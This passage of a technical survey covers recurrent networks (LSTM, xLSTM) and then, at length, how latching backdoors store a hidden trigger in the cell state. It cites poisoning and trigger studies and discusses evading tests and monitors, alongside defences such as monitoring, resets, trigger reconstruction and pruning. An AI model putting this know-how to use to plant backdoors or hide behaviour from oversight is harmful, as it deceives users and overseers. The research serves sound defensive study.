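|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Arithmetic with remainders, no brackets | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Following moves around a circle | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Sorting | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Finding a missing duplicate | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

An LSTM can solve parity because what it writes depends on what it already holds. A 1 can make the cell write a negative value when the hidden state is positive, and a positive value when it is negative. A single minLSTM cell cannot do this, because a given input multiplies both possible states by the same positive number and adds the same amount to both, so the larger state stays larger. The connection from the hidden state to the gates and the new content makes state tracking possible, and also forces an ordinary LSTM to compute its steps in order.

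The tests cover small networks that answer directly. A transformer can also keep track of a changing fact by writing out intermediate results and reading them back. Some newer recurrent models address the weakness too. Zhou notes, for example, that Mamba-3 improves state tracking by using complex numbers in its state.

### Exponential gates and a matrix memory

Pöppel and colleagues designed xLSTM to overcome three weaknesses they saw in the LSTM: it has trouble revising what it has stored, each cell holds only one number, and it must compute its steps in order. xLSTM has two kinds of cell, sLSTM and mLSTM.

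The sLSTM cell replaces the sigmoid of the input gate with an exponential, i(t) = e^z, where z is the gate's total. The forget gate can be either a sigmoid or an exponential. Because an exponential has no upper limit, the cell also keeps a running sum of its gate values, the normalizer n, and divides by it:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × c̃(t)

n(t) = f(t) × n(t−1) + i(t)

h(t) = o(t) × c(t) / n(t)

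Suppose a network has to search a list for the item most similar to a given one and report the number attached to it. The best item so far has the number 0.3, which the cell stored with z = 0, so i is 1, c is 0.3 and n is 1. A much better match then arrives with the number 0.9 and z = 5, so i is 148.4. If the forget gate stays at 1, c becomes 133.9 and n becomes 149.4. Their ratio is 0.896, so the new number has almost completely replaced the old one. A poor match with the number 0.1 and z = −2 then lowers the ratio only to 0.895.

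An ordinary LSTM can replace a stored value too, but it has to close its forget gate at exactly the right moment. Pöppel and colleagues tested both models on this search task and found that the LSTM replaced stored values poorly and xLSTM did better.

Exponentials can grow too large for a computer to store; in 32-bit floating point, e^z overflows once z reaches about 89. The cell therefore tracks the size of the largest gate contribution and scales c and n down by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

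The mLSTM cell replaces the single number c with a matrix C, which stores pairs of keys and values much as attention does:

C(t) = f(t) × C(t−1) + i(t) × v(t) k(t)ᵀ

The product v kᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is v_a × k_b. To read from the memory, the cell multiplies C by a query q. It then divides the result by the absolute value of n · q or by 1, whichever is larger, where n is the gated sum of all keys.

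For example, if both gates are 1 and the cell stores the value (2, 5) under the key (1, 0) and the value (7, 1) under the key (0, 1), the query (1, 0) returns exactly (2, 5). If the cell then stores the value (4, −3) under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both earlier keys, the same query returns (2.75, 2), a mixture of the first and third values. A matrix for keys with 64 entries can hold 64 pairs without such interference if the keys are all at right angles to each other. An mLSTM cell can therefore store far more than an ordinary cell, but its capacity is still fixed.

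The gates of the mLSTM do not use the previous hidden state, so it can train in parallel. Without that connection, however, it cannot track states: a network with only mLSTM cells scored 0.04 on parity, while one with only sLSTM cells scored 1.00. The sLSTM keeps the connection to the hidden state, so it has to compute its steps in order. Many xLSTM networks combine both kinds of cell.

### xLSTM in language modelling and forecasting

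Pöppel and colleagues changed an ordinary LSTM into an xLSTM step by step and trained each version on 15 billion tokens of text.

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Stack of ordinary LSTM layers | 2,417.9 |
| With shortcuts around the layers | 35.5 |
| With wider layers in each block | 26.0 |
| With exponential gates (sLSTM) | 17.7 |
| With matrix memory added (mostly mLSTM) | 13.5 |

The plain LSTM stack barely learned, but adding shortcuts around its layers was enough to fix that. Much of the difference between old and new LSTMs therefore comes from the network around the cells. Exponential gates and matrix memory then halved the remaining perplexity.

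In a separate test of networks with only mLSTM cells, perplexity was 13.43 when the input and forget gates both responded to the input. It was 13.95 when the input gate was fixed and the forget gates were fixed at values between 0.95 and 0.998. Training failed when the forget gate was fixed at 1. Gates that respond to the input therefore improved average text prediction only modestly once the cell had a large memory and a suitable rate of forgetting.

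With 300 billion training tokens and about 1.4 billion parameters, xLSTM reached a perplexity of 8.89, compared with 9.14 for Mamba and 9.44 for Llama. Its lead over Mamba was much smaller on six tests of reading and common sense, where xLSTM averaged 58.5%, Mamba 58.4% and Llama 57.0%.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM with transformers in 672 training runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the same amount of training computation, xLSTM predicted text better, probably because its recurrent step takes less computation than attention, so a larger model can be trained. Among models that were the best size for their training computation, xLSTMs and transformers of similar size performed about equally well.

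These results have limits. xLSTM's developers ran the comparison, and the transformers followed the Llama 2 design from 2023. All the xLSTM models used only mLSTM cells, the kind that failed the parity test. Average error in predicting text is a weak measure of whether a model can recall a particular detail from far back. On a separate recall test with up to 256 pairs, Pöppel and colleagues treated transformers as the standard to match, and xLSTM did best among the non-transformer designs.

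xLSTM has also spread to forecasting. TiRex, a model with 35 million parameters built from sLSTM cells, can forecast series it has never seen in training. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), a survey, explains that it treats the future as missing data instead of feeding its own predictions back in, which keeps early mistakes from building up. The survey calls TiRex the only recurrent model of this general kind, but *TempoPFN* (2025) had already presented another, with a simpler recurrence that can train in parallel. The successor *TiRex-2* (2026) alternates mLSTM and sLSTM blocks and handles several related series at once.

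The newer cells do not always justify the resources they need. In *Benchmarking Transformer and xLSTM for Time-Series Forecasting of Heat Consumption*, Wahl, Bayer and colleagues (2026) predicted the hourly heat demand of 25 German buildings. The table gives each model's errors in kilowatt-hours for 24-hour forecasts, using the inputs that worked best for that model. The root mean square error gives extra weight to large mistakes.

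| Model | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 24.9 | 11.7 |
| LSTM | 25.1 | 11.3 |
| Transformer | 27.1 | 12.8 |
| xLSTM | 21.7 | 11.8 |

xLSTM made fewer large mistakes, but its average error was slightly higher than the LSTM's. It also depended on weather and building data: with past consumption alone, its root mean square error rose to 69.9. Wahl and colleagues averaged the xLSTM results over only two training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The feedforward network, which read up to 72 hours of past consumption as a single input, did almost as well as the LSTM with no recurrent memory at all. Wahl and colleagues conclude that for this task the newer models gain little accuracy for the extra computation.

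## How a hidden trigger can be kept in the cell state

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored agent as one that acts almost like a clean agent until the trigger appears, then shifts towards a behaviour the attacker has chosen. The attacker typically trains a model for somebody else, as a contractor might, or publishes one for others to download.

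An LSTM can store a record of the trigger in its cell state and act on it after the trigger has left the input. In a network without memory, the behaviour caused by the trigger ends when the trigger leaves the input.

### Rule, record and changed behaviour

A backdoor that uses memory has three parts, which descriptions often run together:

| Part | Where it is | When it exists |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that recognizes the trigger | Weights | From training onwards, in every copy of the network |
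| The record that the trigger appeared | Cell state | From the trigger until the cell loses the value or a reset clears it |
| The changed behaviour | Outputs | When the network uses the record |

Suppose a robot must turn left or right at the end of a corridor, and one cell stores whether a trigger has appeared. The input gate opens to 0.95 at the trigger and stays at 0.001 otherwise. The candidate is also 0.95 at the trigger, so the cell state rises from 0 to 0.90. With a forget gate of 0.999, 0.74 remains after 200 steps. At the junction, the output gate opens to 0.95 and the hidden state becomes 0.60. If the score for turning left is 12 times the hidden state minus 4, applying a sigmoid gives a probability of 0.96. Without the trigger, the probability is 0.02.

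The weights are the same in both runs. An inspector who examined the robot before it entered the corridor could find the rule in the weights but no record of the trigger in the cell state. Halfway along, the cell state would be 0.81 in the run with the trigger and about 0 in the other. If the output gate stayed at 0.02 until the junction, the hidden state in the run with the trigger would be only 0.013, and the robot would behave normally until then. *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) compares such a delay to the incubation period of a virus.

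A network can also detect a trigger in one place and control the resulting behaviour from another. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied transformers with a harmless backdoor, in which certain Latin phrases make the model continue an English text in French or German. They broke the models' activations into simpler features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, yet removing them rarely stopped the change of language. Removing selected features from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, had more effect, lowering the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points.

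### Backdoors with and without latching

If the robot's forget gate were at 0.5 instead of 0.999, the trigger would still write 0.90 to the cell. But even with the output gate open, the probability of turning left would fall below 0.2 within two steps, so the backdoor would work only while the trigger was visible or had just disappeared. Most early backdoors had no lasting effect. For example, one made a classifier mistake a stop sign with a sticker for a speed limit sign, but it didn't affect how the classifier read the next sign without a sticker.

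A latching backdoor can stay active until a reset or for a set time. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a timed backdoor in an LSTM that assigns computing jobs to machines. After the trigger, the network made bad assignments for a preset period of three to seven steps, then returned to normal. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of cases on average, and without the trigger the network kept 97.8% of its normal performance.

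The trigger in this study was a pattern in four to six consecutive observations. In a simple example, the second value is less than 20 below the first, and the third is more than 10 above the second. No single value has to look unusual, and the network needs memory both to recognize the trigger and to act on it afterwards. A cell whose value fades slowly could control how long the effect lasts. With a forget gate of 0.8, a stored value of 0.90 stays above 0.2 for six more steps and then drops below it. Yu and colleagues do not report which cells, if any, worked this way.

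A network with memory does not automatically latch a trigger. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into agents that choose actions using a learned model of their surroundings. The trigger was a magenta ball in the camera's view. They measured the distance between the agent's action and the one the attacker wanted, where 0 is a perfect match. The table shows the results for a recurrent agent on one task.

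| Training | Distance while the ball is visible | Distance after it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Backdoor trained only for the time the ball is visible | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Backdoor also trained for the time afterwards | 0.02 | 0.01 |

On a second task, training for the time afterwards reduced the later distance by less, from 0.61 to 0.27. The agent had the memory it needed in both tasks, but the effect lasted much better when the agent was trained to maintain it.

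### The argument in four premises

The case that an LSTM can hide a latching backdoor rests on four premises:

1. Its gates can latch an event that lasts one step.
2. Training can tie the latch to a rare pattern.
3. Later behaviour can depend on the stored record.
4. Ordinary tests never show the pattern, so they do not reveal the backdoor.

### Latching a one-step event

In the naming task, LSTMs learned to hold one symbol for about 1,000 steps, which supports the premise that gates can store a brief event. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested the same ability when the stored value can change. Its strings consist of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" leaves the memory as it is, and after "read" the network must give the last bit written. In "w 1 i 0 i 0 r", the answer is 1.

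The strings had 512 symbols, and 80% of the training instructions were "ignore". Liu and colleagues then tested the networks on strings with 98% "ignore", where the last write was often much further back. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 training runs. Transformers made occasional errors, even after 20 times as much training. Liu and colleagues caution that recurrent networks may still fail at extremely long lags.

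Researchers who build backdoors have been more cautious about LSTM memory. Yu and colleagues mostly kept both the trigger and its effect to ten steps or fewer. They cite Zhao and colleagues' proof that LSTM memory fades, but that proof applies only to the very long run. In another test, Yu and colleagues extended the effect to 42 steps.

Fan and colleagues found that gates may learn nothing from long examples alone. This offers little protection either, because whoever controls the training also controls how soon after the trigger the behaviour has to change.

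### The grid-world agent of 2019

Yang and colleagues first showed that training can make a chosen pattern set a latch. Their agent starts at the bottom of a square grid with holes in it and crosses the grid seeing only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it. The user wants it to reach a destination at the top right, and the attacker wants it to go to the top left. The trigger is a coloured patch that appears in the agent's view for a single step. During training, the agent earned its reward for reaching the user's destination if no trigger had appeared, and the attacker's if one had.

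The network had two LSTM layers with 64 and 32 units. Yang and colleagues compared this agent with a normal one of the same design over 1,000 trials per type of grid. On the 17 × 17 grids with 30 holes used in training, the two agents reached the user's destination in 94.8% and 93.4% of trials without a trigger.

The sentence reporting these figures uses "backdoor" for both agents, which must be a mistake. The tables omit this grid size but include 19 × 19 grids with 38 holes, where holes also cover about 10% of the squares. On those grids, the normal agent succeeded in 95.2% of trials and the backdoored agent in 93.7%, so the 94.8% is almost certainly the normal agent's.

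| Grid | Holes | Normal agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11 × 11 | 11 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 90.6% |
| 15 × 15 | 15 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19 × 19 | 38 | 95.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| 23 × 23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

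In the last column, success means that the agent reached the attacker's destination. On grids near the training size, one step of the trigger redirected the agent in more than 90% of trials. These figures come from one agent of each kind, but Yang and colleagues report that they could put the backdoor into most of the network sizes they tried.

### A lasting shift in the cells

To see how the agent kept the record, Yang and colleagues ran both agents 350 times with the trigger and 350 times without it, on 27 × 27 grids with 90 to 100 holes. The trigger always appeared at step 12. In both agents, some cells did not react to the trigger, and others jumped briefly and then returned to their normal range. Only the backdoored agent had cells that left their normal range at the trigger and stayed outside it for a long time.

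This is a correlation, so Yang and colleagues also changed some of the shifted values by hand while the agent was walking. The agent still avoided the holes but switched destination, and this worked in both directions. The cells therefore held a nearly pure record of which goal to pursue, separate from the skill of walking there. This is the best evidence that later behaviour can depend on a stored record of the trigger.

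Yang and colleagues do not report how many edits they made or how often these succeeded, and they do not compare their edits with random ones of the same size. They conjecture that an LSTM tends to keep long-term information in very few cells. The language model with two number cells fits this conjecture, but the Sokoban agents do not.

### Activation without a trigger

In the empty 23 × 23 grid, the backdoored agent walked to the attacker's destination in every trial, although no trigger had appeared. An empty grid has only one layout, so all 1,000 trials were identical and the 0% success rate in the table reflects one mistake repeated. The larger grids with holes give better evidence. On 27 × 27 grids, the agent reached the correct destination in 99.6% of trials with the trigger and 79.5% without it. Both cases had the same number of holes, so holes cannot easily explain the difference.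 In most of the failures, the agent probably walked to the attacker's destination.

In the empty grid, a cell that kept the record left its normal range between steps 23 and 30, and the agent then changed course. Yang and colleagues also observed a run in which the trigger did appear, but the record suddenly dropped around step 20 and the agent ended up at the wrong destination for that case.

They conjecture that in unfamiliar surroundings an input gate suddenly opens fully or a forget gate suddenly falls. They did not publish recordings of the gates, but the LSTM's equations support part of the explanation. A forget gate can only shrink a stored value towards zero, so if the value moves away from zero, something must have been added through the input gate. In the corridor example, a single step with the forget gate at 0.02 would reduce the record from 0.90 to 0.018, and a single false opening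 of the input gate could create a record of 0.90. The equations do not explain why a particular series of ordinary observations had this effect.

Latching makes such mistakes more harmful. Suppose each ordinary step has a 0.5% chance of setting the record by accident. Without latching, the backdoor would cause one wrong action in 200. With latching, one accident changes the rest of the walk, and the chance of at least one accident over 40 steps is 18%. This may be why the agent did worse without a trigger on the largest grids, where walks take longest.

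The opposite failure occurred on the small, crowded 7 × 7 grids, where the agent reached the attacker's destination in only 54.9% of trials with the trigger. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cells had not yet reached a steady state when the trigger appeared. The short walk may also have contributed, because a late trigger leaves the agent little room to turn back among the holes.

An attacker can reduce accidental activation by training on more varied surroundings or by making the rule stricter, but a stricter rule also misses more real triggers. Yang and colleagues expect attackers to accept these misses, because the user learns nothing from them.

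Language models with backdoors can also respond to more than the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Training can therefore tie a latch to a pattern, but the network may also respond to others the attacker didn't choose.

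### A trigger inside one text

An LSTM that classifies a text only needs to hold information until the last word. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, trained one to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They added to the training data a small number of negative reviews that were labelled positive and contained a trigger sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie". The trained network labelled negative reviews as positive if they contained that sentence.

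| Length of the trigger | Success with 1% of reviews altered | Success with 3% altered | Accuracy on normal reviews, 1% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 82.0% | 99.3% | 84.4% |
| 10 words | 90.3% | 99.1% | 84.0% |
| 15 words | 95.5% | 99.7% | 84.4% |

A clean network classified 84.5% of normal reviews correctly. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Dai and Chen assumed that the attacker could alter part of the training data but not control the training itself.

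The trigger sentence could appear anywhere in a review of up to 500 words. Because the classifier used only the final hidden state, that state had to retain some trace of the trigger after the LSTM had read the words that followed. In *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020), the same researchers measured how much each word changes the hidden state and found that some trigger words changed it more than normal words did.

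This is weaker evidence for long memory than the grid world. Dai and Chen's network read each review both forwards and backwards. If the classifier received the last state of both readings, as is usual, every trigger was within about 250 words of the end of one reading. Dai and Chen also do not report success separately for early and late triggers. Because each review is a separate sequence, a trigger in one review does not affect the next.

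### An opponent's behaviour as the trigger

In the grid world, the attacker can put a patch directly into the agent's view. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) instead wanted a backdoor that an opponent could activate through its actions alone. They used simulated contests between two humanoid or ant-like bodies, such as sumo wrestling and a race to opposite finish lines. The opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still for a while, after which the victim was supposed to lose.

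A short trigger is harder to notice, so the victim had to stay triggered after the opponent started moving again. Wang and colleagues chose an LSTM for this reason. They believed its memory would fade gradually and last a few hundred steps at most, so they also trained the victim to lose quickly. The victim's losing behaviour took 40 to 223 steps on average, depending on the game, which was 12% to 51% fewer than doing nothing.

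The table gives the share of games won.

| Game | Agent without a backdoor | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

The trigger made the victim win much less often, but it did not always make the victim lose. In Run to Goal with humanoids, the victim lost fewer games with the trigger (20.8%) than without it (52.2%), because 69.3% of games with the trigger ended in a tie.

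Longer triggers worked better. In the ant race, the victim won 40.9% of games after a 5-step trigger and 5.0% after a 100-step trigger. A network that always detected the trigger and kept a record of it would respond equally well to both, so these victims either detected short triggers poorly or lost the record of the trigger.

The lower winning rates also do not prove that the cell state held a record for the rest of the game. A humanoid that falls over soon after the trigger can lose even if its cell state keeps no record of the trigger. The same problem affects Yu and colleagues' job scheduler, because a few bad assignments leave long queues. Editing the cell state would have distinguished a stored record from lasting physical consequences, but Wang and colleagues did not do this. The grid-world edits are therefore stronger evidence that behaviour depends on the record than these larger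 experiments are.

### What ordinary tests reveal

The last premise is that tests do not contain the trigger. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) treats a backdoor as behaviour that appears only under specific conditions that typical evaluations do not cover. An attacker who can choose the trigger freely can usually meet this requirement by choosing a rare pattern. If a pattern occurs by chance once in a million steps, a test of 100,000 steps has about a 10% chance of including it.

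Even if the trigger stays hidden in the cell state, the backdoor may show in the network's behavior. Dai and Chen's altered networks scored within about one percentage point of the clean one. In three of the four contests, the backdoored agent won almost as often as a clean agent, but in sumo the gap was 7.4 points. The grid-world agent would have passed a test on its training grids and failed one on an empty 23 × 23 grid. A test can therefore expose a backdoor without showing the trigger if it includes surroundings that activate the backdoor by accident.

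An average score may still hide such accidents, so Huang and colleagues also counted how often an agent came close to the attacker's chosen action when no trigger had appeared. In the task they examined, this happened in at most 0.05% of decisions, so their backdoor was much more selective than the one in the grid world. But they tested the agent in the same simulated task they had trained it on, whereas the grid-world agent made most of its mistakes outside its training conditions.

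### Other networks that can carry a past trigger

Recurrent networks other than LSTMs can also hold a bit. According to *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026), a one-layer Mamba-2, a newer version of Mamba, learned to write, ignore and read bits with 100% accuracy on familiar kinds of strings and 96% on unfamiliar kinds. With two layers, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds was 99%.

Huang and colleagues' agents provide direct evidence about backdoors. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer are recurrent but do not use LSTMs, and TD-MPC2 plans from a short window of recent observations. The table shows the distance to the attacker's chosen action, averaged over two control tasks.

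| Agent | While the trigger is visible | After it has gone | Without a backdoor, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The recurrent agents continued to follow the attacker's choice, while TD-MPC2 returned to normal. In one of these tasks, TD-MPC2's performance dropped by 99.8% when the trigger stayed visible throughout, but by about 18% when it was visible only part of the time. TD-MPC2 could recognize the trigger but not keep a record of it. Training may explain part of the difference between the agents, because Huang and colleagues trained the effect to persist for eight steps in the recurrent agents and only two in TD-MPC2.

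Transformers carry information about an earlier trigger differently. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how a three-word Latin trigger makes a transformer with 8 billion parameters switch to French. In the early layers, attention combines information from the trigger's tokens at the last position of the text. This signal then passes through the remaining layers, and the final layer converts it into a higher probability of French words. Disrupting that position in any layer stopped the switch.

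A transformer can look up the trigger again for each new word as long as the trigger stays in its context. But *mGRADE* (2025) points out that a transformer with a fixed amount of memory cannot retain a stored bit over sequences of arbitrary length.

A record kept in a recurrent state is more compact but easier to lose. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes short inputs that irreversibly overwrite Mamba's hidden state, causing the model to lose earlier information. Such an input could in principle also erase the record of a trigger.

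### What is specific to LSTM

The objection is correct about latching in general, because any network that can carry one bit from an earlier input can, in principle, record that a trigger appeared. LSTM differs from other such networks in how it can store that record.

An LSTM can keep a record of the trigger after the trigger itself is gone. A single number in the state may indicate that the trigger appeared without preserving what it looked like. Someone investigating an incident can still find the trigger in a transformer's context, but may not be able to reconstruct it from an LSTM's current state alone.

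Unlike a GRU or minLSTM, an LSTM can keep the record in its cell state, with the output gate nearly closed, until the network uses it, as in the corridor example. An observer who saved only the hidden state could then miss the record.

No experiment described here shows a backdoor hidden in this way. In the grid-world agent, the lasting shift appeared in the hidden states as well as the cell states, so the output gates did not conceal it.

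## Detecting and clearing a stored trigger

Someone who suspects a backdoor in an LSTM can look for a record of the trigger in the cell state, for the backdoor's rule in the weights, or for the training examples that taught the network that rule. Reading the cell state requires running the network, finding the rule requires a copy of the model, and checking the examples requires the training data, which buyers of a finished model often lack.

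### Monitoring and resetting the cell state

In 2019, Yang and colleagues proposed, but did not test, monitoring the states of an LSTM while it runs. If a state moved into an unusual range, the monitor would alert the user or reset the state. The idea came from their grid-world agent, in which some cells stayed outside their normal range long after the trigger had gone.

In the example of the robot in the corridor, suppose the cell that stores the record stays between −0.1 and 0.1 in ordinary runs, and the monitor resets any cell that leaves its normal range for ten steps in a row. The trigger raises the cell state to 0.90, and ten steps later the monitor sets it to 0. At the junction, the robot then turns left with probability 0.02 instead of 0.96. The ten-step delay prevents needless resets after brief jumps, which also occurred in the clean grid-world agent.

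The monitor has to read the cell state, because a nearly closed output gate can keep the record out of the hidden state. A record spread over many cells would also be hard to notice. If 16 independent cells each shift by one standard deviation, none of them looks unusual, but their sum shifts by four of its own standard deviations. The monitor would need to know which cells to add to detect that shift.

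Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a second pattern that returns the agent to normal behaviour. This may also erase the record of the trigger from the LSTM's states, so an inspector who saved the states only at the end of a run could miss the backdoor.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* provides experimental support for monitoring activations, but not for detecting a stored record. Its agents played the Atari game Breakout, with triggers that blended in with the normal game. Existing methods for sanitizing such agents worked poorly against these triggers, but the agent's network activations still differed when a trigger was present. The paper therefore proposes a classifier that learns from clean runs and flags abnormal activations.

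### What a reset costs

A reset also erases useful memory. A river model that loses its state in early spring no longer has a record of the winter's snow. Feeding it the winter's weather data again could restore that record, but would also restore the record of any trigger in the data. Resetting only the suspicious cell does less damage, unless the network also uses that cell for its ordinary task.

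Resetting the LSTM's state leaves the backdoor rule in the weights, so the same trigger can be stored again at the next step. A reset can also come too late. The backdoored job scheduler that Yu and colleagues built made bad assignments for only three to seven steps, so a monitor that waited ten steps before resetting the state would not have prevented any of them.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a long-lasting shift is not enough to identify a backdoor, because clean networks may need such shifts too. They saw none in their clean agent but expect them in some grids, for example if an agent gets stuck and has to make a long U-turn. In language models, the cells that store a subject's number until the verb also shift for many steps in normal operation.

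Even rare false alarms add up over a long run. If the monitor has a 0.1% chance of a needless reset at each step, the chance of at least one in 500 steps is 39%.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Suppose a company checks 1,000 models, and 10 of them have a backdoor. Its test detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It flags 9 backdoored models and about 50 clean ones, so about 15% of the flagged models have a backdoor. If 500 models had one, the same test would flag 450 backdoored models and 25 clean ones, so about 95% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

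A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged models, would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 15% to 77%. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is unlikely if both tests rely on the same signs.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that activates a suspected backdoor. The search starts with an arbitrary pattern, adds it to many inputs and measures how far the output moves towards a particular wrong answer. It then adjusts the pattern to increase the shift. If a small pattern moves the output towards that answer for almost every input, the model may have a backdoor.

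A latching backdoor makes the search harder, because the behaviour may change long after the trigger. In the corridor example, each attempt would have to run for 200 steps. A forget gate of 0.999 preserves 82% of the error signal over that lag. The input gate is a greater obstacle, because its slope falls from 0.25 when it is half open to about 0.001 when its value is 0.001. Until the candidate pattern resembles the trigger, the gate stays shut and the gradient is of little use for improving the pattern.

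*PolicyCleanse* (2022) is designed for agents that compete with each other, as in the wrestling and racing games that Wang and colleagues used. It uses reinforcement learning to find actions by an opponent that may activate a backdoor, and adds a method for mitigating the backdoor. The paper reports that this worked across various agents and games, including with triggers of different lengths. It acknowledges that the method is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but argues that adapting would make their backdoors weaker and easier to notice.

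### The TrojAI programme

The largest public test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, its final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted programs to detect the backdoored models, and the evaluators ran these programs on models the teams had not seen. Backdoors are probably much rarer among models in use, so a larger share of the programs' detections there would be false alarms.

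One round, Colorful Memory, used 144 agents on a memory task. The agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor to a T-junction, and must turn towards the matching object. The trigger is a certain pattern of wall colours, which makes a backdoored agent choose the other object. The pattern is out of sight by the time the agent goes to either object, so it has to remember both the first object and whether it saw the trigger.

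This is a latching backdoor like the one in the 2019 grid world. The evaluators chose the task because it requires something like a recurrent network, which they thought might make backdoors harder to detect. They acknowledge that the original task is a weak test of memory, because the agent has to update its memory only once.

TrojAI teams mainly used two methods, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. Yang and colleagues had suggested something similar for LSTMs, because their backdoored agents seemed to use more cells to store information. For the TrojAI teams, weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when they had reference models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large models. Trigger reconstruction needed more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider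 it arguably the most successful method, especially for the larger models of later rounds.

False positives were a major problem throughout. A badly trained model can make consistent mistakes that look like a backdoor, so the evaluators had to build accurate models to limit the confusion. Models can also develop accidental weaknesses, which the report calls natural Trojans. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass, and someone could exploit this like a planted backdoor.

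A method that worked for one type of model often failed for another and took significant work to adapt. Good results on image classifiers are therefore weak evidence that a method can find backdoors in LSTMs.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

Further training on clean data might weaken a backdoor even if nobody has found the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested this by training each of their backdoored LSTM agents for 200 passes on 1,000 normal games. The table shows the share of games the agents won.

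| Game | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 23.8% | 39.0% | 49.9% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 9.9% | 5.0% | 47.1% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.9% |
| Sumo | 10.9% | 22.5% | 28.1% |

Fine-tuning recovered about two thirds of the loss in sumo but only a fifth in You Shall Not Pass, and it made the agent worse in the humanoid race. Another 500 passes changed the results by at most about one percentage point.

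Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents kept the losing behavior because normal games rarely contain the trigger. The way gradients work supports this explanation, because clean data does not correct a weight that receives input only from the trigger.

Pruning removes units instead of retraining them. According to Reese and colleagues, it relies on the finding that units involved in a backdoor often activate independently of the units used for normal inputs. In an LSTM, the natural target would be a cell that stays near zero until the trigger appears. But a cell that seems unimportant on ordinary data may still have a legitimate use. For example, the cell for singular subjects mattered only in sentences that Lakretz and colleagues specially constructed.

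Such repairs usually reduce accuracy somewhat, even in a model that never had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### Finding poisoned texts through the hidden state

A defender who has the training data can remove the poisoned examples and retrain instead of repairing the old weights. Chen and Dai developed a method for this, backdoor keyword identification, for LSTM text classifiers. It requires the backdoored model and its training data, but no trusted data or knowledge of the trigger.

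1. Each word gets a score with two parts. One is the largest change in any hidden unit when the LSTM reads the word. The other is the largest change in the final hidden state when the word is deleted, which measures how much of its effect lasts to the end.
2. The five highest-scoring words in each text become its keywords.
3. The method ranks all keywords by average score and by the number of texts in which they are keywords, counted separately for each label.
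4. It removes every text that has the top-ranked word as a keyword, and trains a new network on the rest.

The ranking multiplies a keyword's average score by log₁₀(m) × log₁₀(s/m), where m is the number of texts containing the keyword and s is (0.1 × the total number of texts)². With 25,000 texts in total, this factor is 0 for a keyword found in one text, 3.0 for three texts and 11.1 for 500. A word found in only one text therefore cannot rank first, however high its average score.

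In one test, Chen and Dai added 500 poisoned texts containing the trigger "time flies like an arrow" to 25,000 film reviews. The top-ranked word was "flies". Removing the texts with this keyword took out 492 of the poisoned reviews and only about 13 normal ones.

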